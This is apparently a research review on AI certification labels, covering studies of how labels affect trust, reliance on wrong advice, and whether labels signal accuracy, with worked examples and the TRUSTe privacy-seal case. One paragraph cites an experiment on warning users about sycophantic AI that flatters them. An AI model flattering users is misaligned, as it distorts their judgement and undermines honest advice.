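If a seal's effect depends on trust in its issuer, the certifier's reputation may matter more than its criteria. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) found this in *How to Certify AI*, a study of 203 Germans. They used conjoint experiments, in which participants judge made-up options that differ in several features at once, to measure how much each feature counts. The certifying organisation mattered most for how trustworthy people found the AI. The criteria and the frequency of certification mattered moderately, while codes of conduct and self-certification hardly mattered.

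A respected certification body with undemanding criteria may win more trust than an unknown one that measures error rates, so the market may not reward the stricter scheme.

Kahdan and colleagues also varied what the certifier had examined. For high-risk uses, people put more trust in certification of the AI application itself than in certification of the development process or the management system. This makes sense, since the application is what will affect them. For low-risk uses, people put the most trust in certification of the management system, although users learn least from it about any particular product. Conjoint experiments like this one compare certificates, so they are better at showing which certificate people prefer than how much trust it adds.

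Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked consumers about AI in four areas of decision-making. Consumers approved of government certifiers the most, and of non-profit bodies more than for-profit ones. The scholars whose proposals the paper reviews are less united. Some want the government to certify AI, while others prefer commercial auditors, who already have the staff and experience. A few would leave certification to the developers, because they doubt outsiders can keep up with the technology.

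The Swiss survey had a similar result. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 48.7% of the answers named the government, 37.4% a non-governmental organisation and only 5.3% a company. Yet companies run many of the current schemes, and one company, SGS, now owns the Digital Trust Label. If the researchers repeated their survey and mentioned the new owner, the label might raise trust less than it did before.

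### Why the results differ

Wischnewski and colleagues explained their null result with a "trust tipping point", an idea they took from earlier research. A label raises trust in a system that people don't yet trust much, on this account, but adds nothing once trust has passed a certain level. The Swiss figures fit this to some extent, since trust rose more in the high-stakes scenarios, where it had started lower. But ratings near the top of a scale have less room to rise, which could also explain the difference.

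The tipping point can't easily explain why de Almeida and Tausch got different results. Without a label, average cognitive trust in de Almeida's third experiment was 4.27 on a 1-to-7 scale. Average trust in FinBot without any assurance was 3.16 on a 1-to-5 scale. Both are slightly above the middle of their scales, so the two groups started from similar levels of trust, but only one label raised it.

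The labels came with very different explanations. De Almeida's participants read that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch's participants read that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but also that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Perhaps this sentence kept trust from rising. If so, certifiers could counter over-trust simply by printing a similar sentence next to the label.

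The results from the group with the mathematical proof make this explanation less convincing. Participants in that group read that FinBot was formally guaranteed to function correctly, but their average trust was still only 3.04. They had noticed the information, because they felt they understood FinBot better than the group without any assurance did. So something else in the experiment must have limited the effect of both kinds of assurance. Researchers would have to show the same certificate with and without the warning to find out what the warning does.

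The difference in results may also be partly due to how much other information participants had. De Almeida's participants read a short description of an AI system and saw a label, so they had little else to base their ratings on. Tausch's participants answered questions about their finances in a simulated consultation and looked at a proposed portfolio before deciding how much to invest. Most real purchases are more like Tausch's study, because buyers also have a price, a demonstration and a salesperson to consider. If the amount of other information explains the difference, labels will have less effect in practice than in de Almeida's experiments.

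The issuer's reputation doesn't explain the difference well. TÜV is far better known in Germany than the unnamed foundation in de Almeida's experiments, so its certificate should have had the greater effect. The mention of the European Commission's expert group may have partly made up for the foundation being less well known.

The word "trustworthy" doesn't seem to be responsible either. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked about AI in cars. The choice of word made no significant difference to how people judged specific scenarios, although those who read about "trustworthy" AI expected it to be easier to use and credited it with more goodwill. But nobody in the study saw a certificate, and because both words are favourable, the study can't show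 how either compares with no description.

Labels can raise trust, but how much depends heavily on the setting. The best evidence for an increase is de Almeida's third experiment, because it was large and used separate groups. But its participants judged a system they had just read about and would never use. De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the label was new to participants and that they did not check how participants understood it. Customers might react quite differently to a label after years of seeing it on systems that work well or badly.

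### From more trust to over-trust

In a doctoral dissertation that includes the Swiss study, Scharowski describes the aim as a level of trust warranted by the AI's trustworthiness. The Swiss survey and de Almeida's experiments can't show whether labels bring people closer to that level, because MyJob and the systems in the Swiss scenarios aren't real and have no accuracy to compare with people's trust. Whether a trust rating of 58 out of 100 is too high or too low depends on how good the diagnostic system is. The rating also can't be converted into an expected accuracy, since a person who gives 58 doesn't necessarily expect 58 correct diagnoses in 100.

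The increase shows that trust can change while the evidence on performance stays the same. Such an increase could be justified for the more accurate of the two lending systems described earlier, but could mean over-trust in the other. Whether labels cause more over-trust overall therefore depends on how accurate the certified systems are, and a scheme that doesn't measure accuracy provides no way to find out.

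Researchers could test for over-trust directly by asking participants how many cases in 100 they expect a system to get right, with and without the label, and comparing the answers with the system's measured accuracy. They would also need to watch what participants do, because people don't always act on the trust they report. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, warning users that an AI tended to flatter them lowered their trust in its performance slightly but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

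## Do people follow a certified system when it is wrong?

A certificate may lead people to follow a system's advice more often, including when the advice is wrong. To measure this, researchers have to record what people decide in each case before and after they see the advice. In an experiment published in 2026, Wischnewski and colleagues found that a certificate made people follow more of an unreliable AI's correct advice, but it is not clear whether people also accepted more of its wrong advice.

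### Measuring reliance case by case

The simplest measure is how often a person's final decision matches the system's advice, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. It counts agreement with both right and wrong advice, including cases where the person would have made the same decision without any advice.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two more precise measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Participants first decide alone, then see the advice and decide again.

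- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person held firm.

Appropriate reliance requires high scores on both measures. Someone who follows all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse.

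The loan officer from the earlier example judges 800 of 1,000 loans correctly on her own, and System B judges 650 of the same 1,000 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the loans divide as shown in the table below. The last two columns give invented results for the officer's final decisions, first without a certification label on the system and then with one.

| Her first decision | System B's advice | Loans | Right in the end, no label | Right in the end, with label |
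| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 520 | 520 | 520 |
| Right | Wrong | 280 | 224 | 140 |
| Wrong | Right | 130 | 52 | 104 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| All loans | | 1,000 | 796 | 764 |

Without the label, she corrects 52 of the 130 mistakes she made where the system was right, so her relative AI reliance is 40%. She keeps her answer in 224 of the 280 cases where she was right and the system was wrong, so her relative self-reliance is 80%. With the label, she corrects 104 of the 130 mistakes (80%) and keeps her right answer in 140 of the 280 cases (50%).

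The label doubled her use of good advice, but it also raised her mistakes from 204 to 236. She would have made 200 with no advice. A researcher who reported only the first measure would miss the extra mistakes. The agreement fraction, which rises from 70% to 83%, doesn't show them either.

With system A, which is right 95% of the time, the same change in behaviour would help her. The system would be right on 190 of the 200 loans she first misjudged and wrong on only 40 of those she first judged correctly. Her correct decisions would rise from 868 to 932.

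Both measures leave out cases in which the person's first decision and the advice agree, because these cases don't show whether the person relied on the system. But wrong advice can do harm in these cases too. Lab Manager's *Study shows people place too much trust in AI* describes a simulation in which robots gave people unreliable advice. When a robot agreed with their first choice, participants almost always kept it and felt more confident that it was right. A certificate could strengthen this false confidence, and neither measure would detect it.

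Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, object that someone who could always tell when the AI was wrong would probably not need its help. Perfect scores on both measures are therefore unrealistic, but researchers can still check whether a certificate improves one score while lowering the other.

### Certified systems that disappoint

Wischnewski and colleagues, whose earlier study found no general effect of seals on trust, ran an online experiment in which 644 people worked with an AI that identifies bacterial infestation. Participants used either a certified or an uncertified system, and the systems also differed in reliability. The researchers measured trust before and after use. The results here come from OwnYourAI's summary of the study, *Certified But Imperfect*.

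Before using the AI, participants trusted the certified system more (an average rating of 3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less inclined to watch it for mistakes (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either rating, and the system's reliability mattered most.

The certificate still affected trust indirectly. When a system performed badly, people who had seen a certificate felt a greater gap between what they had expected and what they got, which psychologists call an expectation violation. This gap lowered their trust. A company that certifies a poor system may therefore lose some of the trust it gained if its customers find out how poor the system is.

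Seeing a certificate also led users of the unreliable system to follow correct advice more often, as measured by relative AI reliance. OwnYourAI interprets this as a move towards appropriate reliance, but the loan officer's relative AI reliance also rose while her decisions got worse. Telling the two situations apart requires the result for relative self-reliance, which the summary doesn't give.

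There is some reason to suspect that acceptance of wrong advice rose too. A certificate is the same for every case, so it can't directly help a user distinguish right advice from wrong. It could help indirectly if it made her check the advice more carefully, but participants with a certified system started out less vigilant. More likely, the certificate made them more willing to follow advice in general, which would lead them to accept more right advice and probably more wrong advice as well. It may, for example, have kept them from giving up on the system after its first mistakes.

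### Handing over money

The robo-advisor study by Tausch and colleagues also measured behaviour, namely how much of their €100,000 participants gave to FinBot, an imaginary adviser that invested by itself. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes delegation, in which users choose whether to trust a system as a whole, from decision support, in which they decide case by case how far to use it. The FinBot study tested delegation. Participants could not reject a particular investment, so their choices can't show whether they would have recognised a bad one.

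Neither the certificate nor the mathematical proof raised trust, but at first sight the proof seems to have raised investment. People gave the FinBot with the proof a median of €65,000, compared with €50,000 each for the certified one and the one without assurance. The question in the paper's title is whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior".

The evidence doesn't show that the seals changed people's behaviour. The averages were much closer than the medians, at €56,020 for the proven FinBot and €51,673 for the one without assurance, and Tausch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. Many participants chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people choosing a different one could move the median a lot. The researchers suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people noticing, which is possible, but they would first have to show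 that the behaviour changed.

However, differences in trust explained about a quarter of the variation in the sums invested, so a certificate that did raise trust might also raise investment.

Tausch and colleagues also expected people to lose more trust after a financial loss if the adviser was certified or proven. The trust ratings did not clearly support this, and the ratings of mistrust and dependability did not support it at all. This differs from the result for the bacteria-detecting AI, perhaps because the certificate had not raised trust in FinBot before the loss, so customers had no higher expectations to disappoint. It may also have contributed that customers read that unfavourable markets were partly responsible and experienced only one result, whereas users of the bacteria-detecting AI worked with the system itself.

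### When advice gets worse

Over-trust would do less damage if people noticed when a system's quality declined and adjusted their behaviour. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether people do this in a study of 131 participants that did not involve certificates. Participants sorted 216 images into two categories. Some classified geometric shapes by rules they had to learn from examples, and others judged whether pictures were real or generated by AI.

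Participants sorted images alone in the first session. In the second, on a later day, they sorted the same images with advice from a supposed AI. The researchers had made up the advice, so they knew when it was wrong. It was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45%, with 24 images at each level, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

Trust fell as the advice got worse, and it did not recover when the advice improved. The paper's abstract reports an increase in trust, but its results and discussion sections report a fall. In *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an announcement by TRR 318, the research programme behind the study, Peters also says that participants trusted the AI "less and less".

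The first drop in accuracy, from 90% to 75%, made no clear difference to trust. But participants had little chance to notice it, because this stage lasted only 24 images and had about six errors instead of two or three. A buyer who sees a system a few times in a demonstration would have the same difficulty.

Although their trust stayed low, participants used the later advice about as much as before. They sorted the last 72 images about as well as the first 72, and in both phases they did better than they had alone.

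Across the second session, participants' answers matched the advice 86% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. When the advice contradicted their answer from the first session, they switched to the advised answer 74% of the time if the advice was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong. Because there were only two categories, these rates correspond to a relative AI reliance of about 74% and a relative self-reliance of about 65%. Both reliance figures are approximate because the sessions were at least a day apart, and some participants may have changed their minds without the advice.

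People who reported more trust gained more from right advice (correlation 0.38) but also lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). This fits the idea that trust makes people more likely to follow advice but no better at judging it. A certificate that raises trust could have the same effect. The correlations don't prove that trust was the cause, because people who found the task hard may have trusted the AI more and also followed its advice more often.

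Peters and Scharlau also told half the participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These participants still accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for the others. A general warning printed next to a certification label might have just as little effect. However, the participants read the instruction only at the beginning, and the researchers mention another experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed visible did reduce over-reliance.

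### Learning from mistakes

Over-trust caused by a label may be temporary, because people can learn from experience how good a system is, but only if they can see its errors. The experiment with the bacteria-detecting AI gives some support to the idea that over-trust is temporary, since reliability determined trust after use.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) showed 218 people the CVs of six job applicants, along with an AI's rating of each applicant's suitability, and asked them to rate the applicants themselves. The AI's rating was 40% too low for three of the applicants. Participants trusted these ratings less and departed from them more. The violation of participants' expectations accounted for the whole effect on trust.

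The participants could do this because they had the CVs. Hunsicker and colleagues point out that a person needs information other than the system's output to notice that the output is wrong. More information from the system itself may not help. The half of the participants who also received explanations of the AI's ratings stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than the other half did.

Participants in the simulation described by Lab Manager were not told whether their decisions were right. When a robot disagreed with them, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. About 70% of their first choices were right, but only about 50% of their final ones were, so they would have been right more often if they had ignored the robots.

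Professional knowledge can partly make up for missing feedback. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an experiment with mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings even before they learned the correct answer. But over the 21 cases, trust declined in one series and stayed fairly stable in another, so what people learn about a system depends partly on which cases they see. The seriousness and timing of errors also affect trust, according to *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025).

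People can notice some of a system's errors and still judge it poorly. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), participants classified samples with the help of a biased AI. Even without a warning, 81.6% said they had noticed errors. But those who accepted the biased advice most readily, and so made more mistakes, tended to find the AI more helpful. If a company asked its staff how useful a certified system was, the staff most misled by the system might therefore rate it highest.

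People who work with a biased AI can learn to make its mistakes themselves. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) compared 100 people who had worked with a biased AI to 99 who had worked alone. After the AI's help ended, the first group continued to make more errors than the second. Users who have picked up a system's bias will find it harder to notice, because the wrong advice now matches their own judgment.

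### Errors that nobody sees

In lending, a bank learns about only some of a system's errors from experience. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 applicants would repay their loans, and the bank always follows system B. The system approves 670 people, of whom 610 repay and 60 default. It refuses 330, of whom 290 would have repaid. Its accuracy is 65%, because it was right about the 610 who repaid and the 40 refused applicants who would have defaulted.

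The bank only learns the outcomes of the 670 loans it made, and 610 of those turned out well, so the system seems to be right 91% of the time. An officer who expected 90% accuracy because of the label would find her expectation confirmed, and a few more years of experience would not change that.

Similarly, an employer can see that a new employee is unsuitable but usually doesn't learn how well a rejected applicant would have done. A lender or employer could find out by accepting some of the people the system would reject and seeing how they do, but this costs money when the system was right.

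### People who are subject to the decision

Only the loan officer can follow or overrule the system's advice, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do not apply to the applicant, who is subject to the decision. An applicant's trust shows in other choices, such as whether to apply to this bank or challenge a refusal. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who build or work with AI systems and people affected by the decisions, and found that the factors behind trust differ between the two groups.

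Applicants learn even less from experience than the bank does. A refused applicant sees one decision and usually can't compare it with decisions about other people. Hunsicker and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who did not get credit trusted the system less. Trust that depends on the outcome is a poor guide to accuracy, because a refusal is unwelcome whether or not it is correct, and someone who gets a loan she can't repay has no reason to complain when she receives it.

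Applicants may also have reasons other than accuracy to distrust a system. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that distrust can be justified when there is good reason to believe that someone is using a system against the interests of the person affected. A bank that loses more from one default than it earns from several good loans might prefer a system that refuses many people who would have repaid. Applicants would have good reason to be wary of such a system, even if the bank could rely on it and profit from it.

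A certification label could harm these applicants by discouraging them from objecting. Most people in the Swiss survey said a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. A refused borrower who accepts the decision might not ask for the human review that the Digital Trust Label obliges providers to offer, and that review might be the only way to discover the mistake. However, people who have just lost a loan or a job may object whatever label the system carries.

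## Is it reasonable to infer accuracy from a label that does not cover it?

A patient who sees a privacy and security label on a diagnostic program may conclude that its diagnoses are good. The auditor never checked the diagnoses, but the conclusion may still be reasonable. Diners may reasonably expect better food in a restaurant with a spotless dining room, because an owner who cares about cleanliness often cares about the food too. A label is evidence of accuracy if accurate systems obtain it more often than inaccurate ones do. But people may also expect accuracy from a labelled system when no such pattern exists.

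### Why people expect a labelled system to be accurate

One possible reason is the halo effect, the tendency for a good impression of one quality to raise opinions of others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers who rated a man highly for his physique also tended to rate him highly for intelligence and leadership. The halo effect would explain why de Almeida's participants thought a labelled hiring system both more competent and more caring. But the participants may instead have reasoned that certified systems are probably better, and the experiments did not distinguish between the two explanations.

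People rely on simple cues, such as an expert's name, when they can't or don't want to examine the details. In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had students listen to arguments for a new final exam. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated by then responded mainly to the speaker's expertise. Someone choosing an AI system without published accuracy figures may care a great deal about the choice and still have only cues to rely on. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warns companies that seals are especially persuasive for claims that consumers can't check themselves. The closest test on AI is the German study by Kahdan and colleagues, in which the certifier's identity mattered more than its criteria.

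That result also fits a third explanation, that people transfer their trust in a certifier to the product. This explanation has the most direct support from AI research, since Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals raised trust among people who already trusted the issuer. Whether the transfer is reasonable depends on what the certifier examined. An inspection company may deserve its reputation for checking brakes and still know little about medical diagnosis.

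Customers may also misunderstand what a label covers. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit covers and what the public thinks it covers. Houston and Taylor (1999) reported one for WebTrust, a seal that accountants awarded to online shops. Consumers took it as assurance about the quality of the goods, which it didn't cover. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, thought that web users treated seals as general signs of good business practice, but did not test this. The Swiss interviewees noticed that the Digital Trust Label lacked accuracy figures, but the researchers had discussed the criteria with them. A customer who sees only the mark on a website may not notice that the figures are missing.

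Finally, people may assume that any product on sale works. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) describes a study in which 600 people in Singapore graded descriptions of imaginary AI companies. A company that fully explained how its technology worked got a grade 1.82 points higher than one that explained nothing. Following international standards instead of the company's own added 0.62 points. Technology that could handle a variety of complex situations, and not only standard ones, added just 0.14 points. The researchers interpret this to mean that participants assumed the technology would work well enough for their ordinary needs.

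Prissé and colleagues did not ask participants whether this was the reason. Even the weakest technology in the study could "perform its tasks in standard environments", so no participant graded a company whose product failed at ordinary work. The small effect therefore shows that participants cared little about extra capability, but it doesn't show that they would have ignored a high error rate. The descriptions also didn't mention certification, so the study can't show whether a label strengthens the assumption.

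### What buyers should conclude from silence

A buyer can learn something from the fact that a seller hasn't published an accuracy figure. Suppose four companies sell systems that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Each company knows its own figure and could prove it at no cost. Buyers know the four figures but not which company has which.

If none of the four companies publishes its system's accuracy, buyers expect the average, 75%. The company with the 90% system therefore gains by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 70%, so the company with the 80% system publishes too. That leaves an average of 65%, so the company with the 70% system also publishes. Only the company with the 60% system has no reason to publish, and buyers can work out its accuracy anyway.

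Economists call this process unravelling. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) traces the idea to several economists, including Grossman and Milgrom, who each published a version of it in 1981. Unravelling depends on sceptical buyers. If buyers kept assuming that a silent company was average, the companies with the 60% and 70% systems could both profit from staying silent.

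In practice, many sellers don't disclose quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, treats the reasons as a central question. A company with an accurate system may stay silent because testing is expensive, or because buyers can't compare its figure with one that a competitor measured on easier cases. It may also be wary of legal limits on accuracy claims.

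Another reason is that some companies don't know how accurate their systems are. As *Certification Design with Common Values* explains, Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with poor results can then hide among sellers with no results. Suppose there are 100 companies at each of the four levels of accuracy, and half the companies at each level have tested their systems. The tested companies at 80% and 90% publish their figures. Those at 60% and 70% stay silent, as do the 200 untested companies, and the average accuracy of the silent companies is just under 72%. A company that knows its system is right 70% of the time therefore gains a little by saying nothing. Silence still counts against a seller, but much less than in the first example.

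The Digital Trust Label's criteria require a company to have mechanisms for assessing its system's accuracy, so a labelled company should know the figure. If it doesn't publish it, a buyer has more reason to be suspicious than with an unlabelled start-up that may never have run a proper test. In this respect, it is a mistake to let the label reassure you about accuracy.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are sceptical enough when information is withheld. In their experiment, one player had some information and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who then had to act with or without it. The first players revealed favourable information, tended to withhold unfavourable information, and correctly predicted how others would react to their silence. But many of the second players thought the withheld information was more favourable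 than it was.

Players were overly optimistic in this way when they did not get repeated feedback. The experiment was an abstract game, not a purchase, but many AI users, like the loan officer described earlier, also get little feedback.

### When a label is evidence of accuracy

A certifier doesn't have to measure accuracy for its label to be evidence of it. What matters is how often accurate and inaccurate systems obtain the label. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence, shows how much a user should conclude:

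P(accurate | label) = P(label | accurate) × P(accurate) ÷ P(label)

The term on the left is the probability that a system with the label is accurate. P(accurate) is the share of all systems that are accurate, and P(label) is the share that have the label. Edelman used the rule to show that a web seal should raise a user's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones.

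Suppose "accurate" means right at least 90% of the time, and 100 of 200 systems meet this standard. The table shows three possible cases.

| Accurate systems with the label (of 100) | Inaccurate systems with the label (of 100) | Chance that a labelled system is accurate | Chance that an unlabelled system is accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 30 | 67% | 36% |
| 40 | 60 | 40% | 60% |

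Suppose there are 100 accurate systems and 100 inaccurate ones. If 60% of each group has the label, the label is no evidence of accuracy, and a user who becomes more confident on seeing it is making a mistake. If 60% of the accurate systems and 30% of the inaccurate ones have it, 60 of the 90 labelled systems are accurate, so the label raises the chance that a system is accurate from 50% to 67%. If 40% of the accurate systems and 60% of the inaccurate ones have it, the chance falls to 40%, and the user would do better to choose a system without the label.

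Even in the favourable case, people can read too much into the label. A user should be 67% confident that a labelled system is accurate, so 90% is too high. The right level of confidence also depends on how common accurate systems are. If only 10% of all systems were accurate, the same label would raise the chance from 10% to 18%, and a labelled system would still probably be inaccurate.

### Privacy seals on websites

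To test whether a label predicts a quality it doesn't cover, researchers have to compare certified and uncertified products on that quality. Edelman did this for websites. From the late 1990s, many sites displayed privacy seals from TRUSTe or BBBOnline, a programme of the Better Business Bureau, a network of organisations that handle consumer complaints. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

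| Seal | Certified sites rated untrustworthy | Uncertified sites rated untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, which is the unfavourable case from the previous example. Still, 94.6% of the certified sites were trustworthy, so a cautious user would have been right to trust most of them, though not because of the seal. BBBOnline's sites did better than average, but only three were untrustworthy, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

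Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, to address the objection that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which can fail an automatic test in more ways than a simple page can. TRUSTe's sites still did worse, though the effect was weaker.

TRUSTe is a useful comparison for AI labels because it certified websites' privacy policies and practices but didn't limit how many emails a site could send or prohibit spyware. It relied largely on what sites reported about themselves. One certified site, Maxmoolah, promised free gifts and had a privacy policy that allowed it to pass on visitors' email addresses. A test address given to the site received 485 different emails a week. A visitor who took the seal as a sign that the site was generally decent would have been badly wrong, even if the site followed its own policy exactly.

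Edelman explains the result by adverse selection, meaning that the sellers most eager to take part are those buyers should most want to avoid. A dubious shop may gain a lot from a seal, but a well-known one gains little because customers already trust it. If the seal is easy to get, many dubious sites will apply. BBBOnline made its seal harder to get by evaluating applicants in detail and requiring a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

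Edelman suggests that it can take a long time for users to learn to ignore a worthless seal, and for companies to stop paying for it, because the first members give the seal a good name. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites it certified in January 2006. Edelman had only recent safety ratings, so he had to assume that the sites had not changed their behaviour. If the same thing happened to an AI label, its early record would be a poor guide to the companies that joined later.

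TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, which Edelman had circulated before publication. It replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before it got the seal. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's result, because the process may have improved every site that went through it even if those sites were still worse, on average, than sites that never applied.

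TRUSTe also skipped some of the checks it had promised. In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with the company over its claim to recertify every site each year. According to the complaint, TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also recertified sites whose privacy policies still described it as a non-profit, although it had become a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The settlement became final in March 2015 (FTC, 2015).

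The FTC didn't allege that the sites were unsafe, but the case shows that buyers can't always rely on a label even for what it is supposed to cover. It also shows that non-profit status doesn't ensure that a certifier is careful. TRUSTe began missing checks two years before it became a for-profit company, and Edelman's unfavourable figures also predate the change.

### What certifiers gain by revealing little

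Even an honest certifier that measured accuracy perfectly might choose to tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that under certain conditions a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

To illustrate, suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth €1,000 to a buyer, so the four AI systems are worth between €60,000 and €90,000. This time, the companies can't prove their accuracy themselves. The certifier labels any system that is right at least 60% of the time, which all four are. Buyers can't tell the four apart, so they pay the average value of €75,000 for a labelled system. They assume that a company without the label has the worst system, and would pay it only €60,000. The label is therefore worth €15,000 to each company, so the certifier can collect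 almost €60,000 in total.

The certifier would earn less by publishing exact figures. The company with the 60% system wouldn't pay to have its figure published, and the company with the 70% system would pay no more than €10,000. If every company had to pay the same fee, the certifier could earn about €30,000 at most, for example by charging three companies €10,000 each. It earns twice as much from the vaguer label, even though that label gives buyers no information, and they would pay the same €75,000 for each system if the certifier didn't exist.

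Competition between certifiers can change this, and in Lizzeri's model it may lead them to reveal everything. Many AI schemes already compete. But sellers decide which scheme to apply for, and *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) argues that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose what information to provide. This fits what happens in other industries. *Coarse Grades* reports that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, typically keep the exact results behind their pass/fail labels confidential.

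A less precise test can leave buyers better informed. In the model by Asseyer and Weksler, a regulator who wants the market to be as transparent as possible prefers a less precise test than the one that would earn the certifier the most. More sellers then get certified, which makes buyers more suspicious of those that aren't. A rough accuracy test that most companies took could therefore be more useful than a precise one that only a few could afford.

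In the example, the accuracy of the four systems was fixed. Real companies can improve their systems, but they have less reason to do so if buyers can't see the result. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) makes this point about Lizzeri's model, arguing that when quality depends on what producers invest, certifiers have to reveal information to give producers an incentive to invest. A company that has promised its customers a certificate by spring may well move its engineers from reducing errors to preparing for the audit. If the audit covers encryption but not accuracy, encryption will probably improve, but accuracy may not.

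Cihon and colleagues describe a related problem, the "waterbed effect", in which narrow criteria improve one thing and make another worse. Their example is a performance standard that AI systems can meet only by using more computing power and energy. Accuracy could suffer in a similar way. A company that deletes customer data early to satisfy a privacy criterion might have fewer cases left on which to test its system. The privacy rule could still be right, but a label that covers only privacy would not show any resulting loss of accuracy.

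Certifiers do have a reason to be strict, because they lose business if their name becomes worthless. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a study of certification markets, describes established certifiers as investing in accurate information to protect their reputation, but periodically cutting that investment to save money. They can get away with the cuts for a while because customers find it costly to switch and hard to judge a certifier's work.

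BBBOnline's history suggests that strict certification may not succeed commercially. Its detailed evaluations caused a backlog, and it reported only 631 privacy certificates in total. It later stopped taking new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. TRUSTe, which had worse results, had far more members.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, created a small market for AI systems of hidden quality. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a photo showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Participants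 earned money for correct decisions and learned after every decision whether it was right.

Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy figure for each. Every good system had a high figure, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in tests despite being trained on poor data. The table shows how often participants who used an AI picked a bad system.

| Bad systems among the ten | Only names shown | Accuracy figure shown |
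| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 32% | 6% |
| 6 | 57% | 35% |
| 9 | 92% | 85% |

People who saw only names did no better than if they had chosen at random. When there were three or six bad systems, the accuracy figure helped participants get roughly one more decision right in every ten. It helped them choose a better system when they used AI, but didn't make them use AI more often.

With nine bad systems, the figure hardly helped. Three of the four systems with a high figure were bad, so someone who always chose from these four would usually have picked a bad one. Another group of 30 people faced nine bad systems but also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which let them identify the good one with certainty. They chose a bad system only 8% of the time. But they handed over only 58% of their decisions, even though the good system was probably much better at the tasks than they were.

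Participants also overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates hardly improved, although they got feedback after every decision. In the two groups with nine bad systems and incomplete information, people still handed over about a third of their decisions to an AI system. This is stronger evidence of misplaced optimism than the experiment by Jin and colleagues, because feedback did not correct it.

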